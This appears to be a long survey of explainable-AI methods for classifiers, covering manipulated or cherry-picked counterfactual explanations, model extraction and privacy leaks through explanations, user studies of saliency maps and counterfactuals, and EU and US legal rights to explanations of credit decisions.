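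The main test used data on American communities, which a model classifies by risk of violent crime. The table gives the average distance to a low-risk counterfactual.

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after the alteration | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| The same, favouring fewer changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
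| Guided by typical cases | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

The gap between the first two columns is small except with DiCE, where it might have made an auditor suspicious. The manipulated network for the first method was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so its accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation. On German credit data, which had far fewer features, the alteration only about halved the distance.

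Slack and colleagues tried three protections. Starting the search from a randomly shifted copy of the input cut the advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times, but the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. A much smaller network was also harder to manipulate, but its accuracy was about eight percentage points lower. Limiting the search to fewer features worked with little loss of accuracy. They also called for methods that guarantee the closest counterfactual. Such a method, where it is fast enough to use, would find the easy counterfactual from the unaltered data too, because that counterfactual is close to both the altered and unaltered data. The attack assumes that the developer knows which search method the auditor will use.

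### Choosing a convenient counterfactual

A provider with something to hide may not need to manipulate anything, because it can choose among many valid counterfactuals. To measure how much choice there is, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and a method that explains decisions by rules on two kinds of model and 40 datasets, and collected 192,000 explanations.

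In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old Native American woman would earn less than $50,000 a year. Two counterfactual methods changed only her capital gains, from $0 to $8,614. Another changed her age to 39, her sex to male, her education to a master's degree and her marital status to never married, but still listed her as a wife. If the model were deciding on a loan, a lender could show her the capital-gains explanation and not mention that another explanation involved changing her sex.

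For random forests, which combine many decision trees, at least one of the ten methods left out any given feature in 99.6% of cases on average. With only the four methods that aim purely for closeness, the figure was 97.0%. These percentages are high partly because counterfactuals are short. With 14 features, a single explanation that changes two of them leaves out 86%. The average also includes features that hardly affect the model, so it does not measure how easily a provider could hide one on which the decision depends heavily. Still, someone who can choose the method can nearly always avoid mentioning a feature they would rather leave out.

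An even simpler way to hide discrimination is to restrict which features a counterfactual may change. DiCE lets its user list these features, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that the explanations will never reveal discrimination if the list omits the sensitive ones. Recourse methods already leave out immutable features such as race, so a provider can hide discrimination by following advice that is sound for recourse.

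Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether an auditor could catch a provider cherry-picking. They call an explanation *cherry-picked* if the provider's own criterion would have ranked another one higher. This is hard to detect because the provider can choose the criterion afterwards. In their example, a lender refuses a woman of 30 with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and changes her age to 31. The first changes two features instead of three, but the second is slightly closer (1.025 against 1.044) if the lender scales the features and measures straight-line distance. The lender can show her the second and plausibly claim that it always picks the closest.

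They then simulated an audit in which the provider shares all its code. The provider claims to run DiCE ten times and pick the result with the fewest changes, but secretly avoids sex, marital status and relationship. Every explanation for the first 10 people was consistent with the claim, but eight of the first 100 were not. An auditor who can't repeat the exact runs has to compare averages, which vary by chance. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features than the unrestricted one. Auditors who have only the explanations and know nothing about the model or the method have practically no way to detect the manipulation.

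Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixed and reproducible procedures instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. An auditor who can query the model can also test it more directly by changing only the gender in each application and seeing whether the decision changes. This test needs no explanation from the provider, but it misses discrimination through features that correlate with gender.

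### Copying the model

Honest explanations carry a different risk, that of revealing too much. In *model extraction*, someone sends inputs to a model and uses the answers to build a copy. Counterfactuals make this easier because they show where the decision boundary lies. Suppose a competitor knows that the income our applicant needs lies within a £100,000 range. Finding it to the nearest £1,000 takes about seven applications if the lender answers only "approved" or "refused", but a counterfactual gives the answer at once. For the toy lender, the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance (an income of 32 and a debt of 1) reveals the entire rule, because the boundary must pass through that point at a right angle to the line from her original application, and only one straight line does so.

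More complex models take more queries to copy. The review *SoK* (2026) describes an attack that copied a model trained on census data about incomes. After 1,000 queries, the copy agreed with the original on about 93% of cases, although the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Even without that knowledge, the attack could outperform an ordinary one with full knowledge of the data and eight times as many queries. In another attack, DualCF, the attacker requests a counterfactual and then the counterfactual of that counterfactual, which gives points on both sides of the decision boundary.

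Decision trees are especially easy to copy from counterfactuals. In the earlier lender example, the closest counterfactual had an income of 35, which is exactly the tree's threshold. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that optimal counterfactuals allow efficient copying of trees and of models that combine many trees, and *SoK* reports that one attack reproduces them exactly. Guaranteeing that counterfactuals are optimal therefore protects against a manipulated search but makes copying easier. Similarly, a varied set of counterfactuals gives an applicant more options and makes it harder to hide a sensitive feature, but it also shows a competitor more of the boundary.

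Saliency maps leak information too. The toy lender's gradient consists of the model's weights, so one map reveals both weights. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies copying models without counterfactuals, cites earlier research finding that attributions reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about explanations in general.

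All these attacks assume that the attacker can submit as many invented cases as the attack requires. That is realistic for a model offered as an online service. A bank that sends one letter to each refused applicant is much less exposed, unless its model is as simple as the toy lender's. (How far the law lets a bank protect its model as a trade secret is a question for a later section.)

### Revealing who was in the training data

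*Membership inference* means trying to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with a certain disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. A model often fits the cases it was trained on more closely than new ones, so a person's distance from the decision boundary can be a clue. Attackers can learn to interpret such clues by training their own models, where they know whose records were included. *Cutpurse* cites a finding that these attacks become more effective when a service also returns counterfactuals.

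Some methods disclose records outright. FACE always ends at a real case, and two of the methods that Brughmans and colleagues compared return the nearest training case that has the other decision. Using real records makes these counterfactuals attractively realistic, but it also means that a refused applicant who receives one sees another customer's data.

The main formal protection is *differential privacy*, which adds enough noise that the result hardly depends on any one person's record. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) applies it to the model, to the program that generates the counterfactuals, or to both, and measures how well a copied model agrees with the original and how good the counterfactuals remain. Noise in the model can make the lender's decisions less accurate. Noise in the generator doesn't affect the decisions, but it can worsen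 the explanations people receive. Making the model private does not by itself prevent copying, because exact counterfactuals still reveal its decision boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) mentions earlier work that anonymises the counterfactuals instead, which protects privacy but also lowers their quality.

The toy lender could blur its boundary by adding a random margin of up to £5,000 to the income it recommends. The applicant would then see a figure between £40,000 and £45,000, on average £2,500 more than she needs. The margin would give her some protection if the lender retrained its model, but a competitor who collected enough of these letters could still find the boundary from the lowest figures.

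## Experiments on whether the explanations help people

A saliency map can pass every automated test and still be useless to the person looking at it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, such as spotting a classifier's mistakes, and compare those who see the classifier's output and an explanation with those who see only the output. Without the output-only group, researchers couldn't tell whether the explanation or the output helped, because people often do better with a good model's output than without it.

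### Finding shortcuts

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two accurate classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model, that recognised horses in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network responded to the horse and rider, while the older model responded mostly to the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered the older model's score for "horse", and pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the model's classification from "car" to "horse".

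The map raised the suspicion, and the edited photographs confirmed it. But someone had to look at the right maps, and people can miss a pattern spread over hundreds of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts a classifier's maps into groups of similar ones. For aeroplanes, it found a group of maps that highlighted the borders of the picture, where software had padded the photographs to make them square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The neural network had learned to use this, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the pattern earlier, when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

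Saliency maps also helped to show that programs that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays can rely on features unrelated to the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published ones. The 408 positive images came from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that label the left or right side of the body. A generative network trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, and the reverse, changed the lungs and often added or removed the letters too.

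The researchers again checked by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between positive and negative X-rays, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and the change was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. Without such checks, a map shows only where a shortcut might be. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly marked the lower lungs and the outline of the heart, while finer gradient maps of the same classifier also marked heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes. The wires and tubes may be shortcuts, or the classifier may hardly use them.

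DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect a shortcut before they computed any map, because the positive and negative images came from different places. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the user has no such suspicion. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They trained some networks to depend on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to rely on none of these.

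The maps don't reveal the problem when the engineer looks only at images without the tag. When the tag is there, the maps tend to mark it whether or not the network uses it. On hand X-rays, the researchers measured how closely the gradient map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The map scored 0.65 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that didn't. On dog photographs, it scored lower for the network that relied on the tag (0.71) than for the one that didn't (0.76). None of the four saliency methods reliably revealed when a network relied on the blurred background.

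They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model, and some were warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
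| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the faulty model a point lower than people who saw only predictions. But the rating from people who saw maps was 3, which is neutral, and a warning did not lower it further. The only group that rejected the faulty model was given both a warning and TCAV, a method in which the user names a concept, such as stripes, and tests whether the network depends on it.

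*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations contain information about unknown shortcuts, though often in a form that people can't see. SpRAy's success with the padding is consistent with this, since a program that compares thousands of maps can find a pattern that a person misses. A person then has to decide whether the pattern is a shortcut and test it.

### Predicting what a model will do

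If an explanation teaches people how a model works, they should be able to predict its output on new cases. Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's answers, either alone or with saliency maps, and then guessed its answers for seven new images without maps. A control group saw maps of whatever catches the eye in a picture, computed without the model, in case any coloured map made people pay more attention.

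There were three tasks. In one, the model told huskies from wolves by the background. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the shares of correct guesses in the last round:

| Training images shown with | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
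| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion clearly helped people see that the model used the background. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave a smaller benefit for the leaves, and no method helped for the foxes.

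By the deletion test, the methods were about as faithful on the foxes as on the other tasks, so a lack of faithfulness doesn't explain the failure. Across the tasks, more faithful methods were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so. Colin and colleagues found a better explanation, which is that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A map that marks the snow behind a wolf gives people nearly everything they need, because snow and grass look different. But a map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour, and the ears of the two species look much alike. Maps had the same limit with the skin-lesion classifiers, where several possible reasons lay in the same place.

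### Spotting a model's mistakes

In practice, people more often have to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people photographs, each with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a saliency map. Others saw a map from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the network, or three similar training photographs with the same label. Two thirds of the photographs had wrong labels, and half of those were adversarial examples.

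| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Smallest area that preserves the score | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, the training photographs helped more than Grad-CAM, and the differences between the maps could be due to chance. On dog breeds, people shown either the training photographs or the second saliency method did significantly worse than those who saw nothing extra. Photographs of a similar breed may make a wrong label look convincing.

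The results are more favourable to maps when adversarial examples are left out and the ordinary images are weighted by how often each kind occurs. On everyday images, a rule that accepts labels above a certain confidence was then correct about 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a map reached up to 88.8%. However, the map that ignored the network brought a similar gain, so the maps may have helped by drawing attention to the object, which people could then name themselves, rather than by explaining what the network did. On dog breeds, which most people can't name, the confidence rule alone did better than people with or without maps (81.1% against 76.5%).

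Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, removed the labels so that people would have to rely on the explanations. They ran 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one, participants saw a picture of a bird, a Grad-CAM map and the network's choice, and judged whether the choice was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. This looks like over-reliance, and Kim and colleagues call it confirmation bias. People missed most of the errors even with the maps, but nobody did the task without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that the maps caused the excess trust.

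In a harder version, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network's answer was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The maps seem to have helped people find the network's answer, which is useful only when that answer is correct.

### Where maps point on medical images

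*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Three other radiologists then marked the same images to show how well experts agree with one another, as *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes. A method scored a hit if its most representative point fell inside the outline. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes, which a coarse grid captures least well, and its results were better when the network's confidence was higher.

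*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) repeated part of the comparison on 520 findings. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The hit rate depended heavily on the type of finding. On images from the hospital where the convolutional network had been trained, its maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which are easy to locate because the heart is large and always in the same place. On X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam, the same network's maps had an overall hit rate of 32.7%.

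Three-dimensional scans are harder still, because a map has to highlight the right slice as well as the right spot within it. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) gave a radiologist 150 maps from each of two models without telling him which model had produced them. The scans showed breast cancer, lung nodules or torn cartilage in the knee. He judged whether each map highlighted a slice that contained the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

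| Scan | Grad-CAM: right slice | Grad-CAM: core | Attention maps: right slice | Attention maps: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The Grad-CAM maps came from a standard convolutional network, and the attention maps came from the researchers' new transformer. The convolutional network was poor at diagnosing knees, which might explain its maps there. But its maps never highlighted the core of a lesion on breast and lung scans either, and it was good at diagnosing those. Only one radiologist judged the maps, and the judgments were partly subjective.

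Like other measures of overlap, these results concern plausibility, not faithfulness. But a doctor who uses a map to find or confirm a disease needs it to highlight the right area, and for many conditions these maps often don't.

### Doctors' decisions

To find out whether saliency maps help doctors, researchers have to measure the diagnoses, because doctors may ignore a misplaced map or find the disease without an accurate one. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it examined, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. Only the first gain was statistically significant. If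 the study had compared only the first and last stages, the maps would have appeared to raise accuracy by six points.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. In a randomised trial, 457 American clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged the likely causes. They were right 73.0% of the time without help. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that marked regions of the X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations could have shown clinicians that the biased model was using irrelevant parts of the image, but most did not act on that. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites the trial as a reason to check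 whether a plausible second opinion pushes doctors towards the wrong decision.

Citations that appear to support advice can have the same effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 46 physicians advice from a language model, some of it with such citations. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the advice was right, a supporting citation raised the rate of adopting the advice from 34% to 77%. When the physician was right and the advice was wrong, it lowered the rate of resisting the advice from 92% to 35%. Citations differ from saliency maps, but these results show how something that looks like a reason can make both good and bad advice more persuasive. Whether that helps on balance depends on how often the advice is wrong.

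*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped participants judge sore throats remotely. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so anything that made people follow it more often would necessarily raise their accuracy. The paper acknowledges this and recommends testing incorrect advice as well.

The strongest result in favour of maps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). It compared heat maps with the model's output alone in two randomised experiments, using models that were sometimes wrong. Workers in an electronics factory looked for faulty products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. The maps raised the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7. Both tasks suit a saliency map well, because the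 defect is usually small and an expert can examine the highlighted area and decide for herself without understanding how the model works.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), eight kidney specialists were 10 percentage points more accurate with a model and explanations of its predictions than without any model. A difference that large could easily arise by chance among so few people, so a study this small can neither confirm nor rule out an effect of that size. The clinicians in the study valued the explanations more than the predictions.

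### Lay people and counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations are meant for people such as refused applicants, but researchers have tested them on such people far less than they have tested saliency maps on image tasks. Psychologists have run some of the most careful experiments. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne used a simulated app that decides whether someone has drunk too much to drive, based on features such as weight, sex and alcohol consumed. Participants saw a series of decisions with one of three kinds of text. A counterfactual explanation described a change that would have altered the decision, a causal explanation named a feature that led to it, and a control text explained nothing. Participants then predicted the app's decisions in new cases and rated their satisfaction and trust.

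Counterfactuals helped the 127 participants predict more accurately than no explanation did, but not more accurately than causal explanations did. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted the app more. *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (2023), by the same researchers, reports the same results from a second experiment with 211 people. If the researchers had asked only for ratings, they would have concluded that counterfactuals explain better.

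People also learned more from features with a few distinct values, such as sex, than from continuous ones, such as weight. Both of our toy lender's features are amounts of money, so this could limit what its applicants learn. An applicant told that an income of 40 would have been enough may remember that income matters without learning what income someone with a different debt would need.

For images, the review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical training saw either counterfactual X-rays from GANterfactual or maps from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The counterfactuals scored significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Other image experiments have been less encouraging. In one mentioned by Colin and colleagues, people tried to find the features that biased a classifier of artificial images. The experimenters knew the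 correct answer because they had generated the images, and people did no better with counterfactual explanations than with none. The tasks differ in what a person has to notice, since an X-ray whose lungs have become cloudy shows an obvious change, while a generated image may differ from the original in several ways at once.

All these participants explained somebody else's case or a made-up one. None had to act on a counterfactual, so the experiments can't show whether one helps a person get a loan.

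### What people prefer

People usually say they want explanations. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments would have given up a model with explanations only for one that was more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points in a low-risk setting such as identifying birds and by 10.9 points in a high-risk one such as driving. Yet the explanations had done little to help them notice errors.

However, experts don't necessarily want saliency maps. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons about software that outlines important structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw the same picture with five additional displays and rated each from 1 to 5 on questions about understanding, detail and usefulness.

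| Display | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Map of the model's certainty at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty of each structure, as a percentage | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images, as a percentage | 3.80 |
| The two most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The saliency map came last, though its gap to the next two displays was within the statistical uncertainty. The surgeons did not rank it clearly above having no extra display. One objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Others complained that it highlighted the most obvious boundaries, when the dangerous ones are those that are hard to see.

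The researchers drew all the displays by hand for this survey, so the ratings concern the idea of a saliency map, not the quality of a real one. The surgeons saw a single still image and made no decisions. A certainty map might mislead them if the model were confidently wrong. But the surgeons asked for a reason to doubt the model in a particular place, which a saliency map does not provide.

Greater trust can disadvantage the person affected by a decision. Researchers at two universities in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026). On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when participants learned how the AI worked,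 and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. The study did not vary whether the ruling was right. Fewer appeals are welcome if the ruling is sound, but if it is wrong, they make the error less likely to be corrected.

### Results across many experiments

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that some maps improved people's performance, while many had no effect or made it worse. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference, and the task mattered more. Maps tended to help people judge the model in cases the model got wrong, but when people had to judge the image, maps tended to help in cases the model got right, as one would expect if people follow the map to the model's answer.

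*Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers on explanations of all kinds. People performed better with an explained model than with no model, but not significantly better than with the model's output alone. The 35 neurosurgeons showed the same pattern.

Explanations can help in particular tasks even if their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. It also estimated that explanations could raise an ideal reader's accuracy by roughly 10% in this task and 15% in judging the sentiment of reviews, compared with the prediction alone. Most of this gain would come from making better use of information already in the texts.

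People might realise more of that gain if they could learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that told participants during the main task how well they were doing. In most other experiments, someone who trusted a convincing saliency map and got the answer wrong never found out. A radiologist sometimes finds out from a biopsy result, but a refused applicant can learn whether the advice she was given was good only by following it and applying again.

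## What the law requires, and whether these explanations help to challenge a decision

An applicant who thinks a lender was wrong to refuse her can contest the decision instead of changing her circumstances and applying again. She first has to find out how the lender reached it, and several laws give her a right to some explanation. None of these laws specifically requires a saliency map or a counterfactual explanation, so lenders have to work out which kind of explanation each law accepts.

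### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law authorises them with safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can express her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding, and legal scholars argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

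The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that they do in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she could not understand her score from this information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the company had done enough.

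An expert appointed by a second Austrian court wanted her to receive her data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The CJEU instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for her to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step does this, but a model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The CJEU added that the Austrian court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

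The toy lender would probably meet the legal requirement by telling the applicant, "We used your income of 30 and your debt of 5, and would have approved you with an income of 40 or with no debt." Saying only "With no debt you would have got the loan" is riskier, because it omits income, and the CJEU also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. A list of attributions would cover both features, but "income −1.0, debt −0.2" means little to someone who doesn't know the baseline. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weights resembled such a list, and the Austrian court found it inadequate.

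The CJEU also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold explanations. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", but the CJEU interprets this broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract, according to Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the rules just by leaving the final decision to the lender.

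### Newer EU rules on credit and AI

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, is more specific. If a lender uses automated processing, even in part, to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, its logic and its risks, a chance to express her view, and a review of the decision. A counterfactual shows how the data affected the decision but reveals little of the assessment's logic, so a lender would be safer also listing the main factors and whether each counted for or against the consumer.

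Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* states that an affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A list of reasons could provide the main elements, but neither saliency maps nor counterfactual explanations describe the system's role, such as whether an employee could have overruled the score. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so borrowers will more often rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

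It is less clear when the right takes effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, which has therefore applied since August 2026. But a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Systems already in use by then are also largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so an old scoring model might stay exempt from Article 86 for much longer.

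### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and "you failed to reach the required score" is not enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. More than four reasons are unlikely to help, according to the commentary, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The toy lender could comply by listing "income" and "debt", as a saliency map would, but without the numbers.

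The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Another compares her with applicants who only just passed. This is a choice of baseline, and it can change the order of the reasons. Suppose that applicants who only just pass have an average income of 34 and an average debt of 2:

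| Comparison group | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (40, 4) | 1.0 | 0.2 | income |
| Applicants who just passed (34, 2) | 0.4 | 0.6 | debt |

The applicant learns both reasons by either method because there are only two features. If there were twenty and room to list only four, the choice of comparison group could determine whether she is told about a particular feature. Giving only the counterfactual would be risky for the lender here, because "debt 0" leaves out income, which is a principal reason by either method.

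In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty does not depend on the circulars. They only interpreted the act and the regulation, neither of which makes an exception for complex models.

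Colorado went further in a 2024 law on high-risk AI systems. As originally passed, it required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how the system contributed and what data it used. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. A list of reasons would have met part of this duty, while a counterfactual would not have shown how the system contributed or where the data came from. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to June 2026 to allow time for revision, so the original text is an example of how a state might write such a duty and may not match what lenders in Colorado must do today.

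### Errors somewhere nearby

Wachter and colleagues held that counterfactuals help people contest a decision by identifying the facts that led to it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) object that Wachter and colleagues did not work out when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed.

They judge a decision by the lender's own standards. A lender wants to approve people who will repay. Since it can't know who will, it approves those whose probability of repayment, given their features, is above a threshold. A refusal can therefore be wrong because the person would have repaid, or because the lender's model or data put her below the threshold when her true features put her above it.

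Suppose our applicant learns that the lender would approve someone with an income of 32 and a debt of 1. She argues that this person is so similar to her that both should get the same decision. Even if the lender agrees, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it may be the other person's approval. Similar people can also deserve different decisions, for example if one is 17 and the other is 18, and only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan contract.

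LIME provides even weaker evidence. The toy lender's weights have the expected signs, so our applicant would find nothing to object to. But suppose another lender's model predicts the probability of repayment, and LIME finds that each extra £1,000 of income *lowers* it by 0.02. If a higher income never really makes repayment less likely, the model seems to be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that it must be wrong somewhere nearby if LIME's weighted sum fits the model well enough. When LIME varies the features independently, the weighted sum's mean squared error must be smaller than the variance of the income term. If the sampled incomes have a standard deviation of £5,000, that variance is (0.02 × 5)² = 0.01. Even then, every decision could still be correct. For example, the model may have estimated 30% where the true probability is 40%, and both are below a threshold of 50%.

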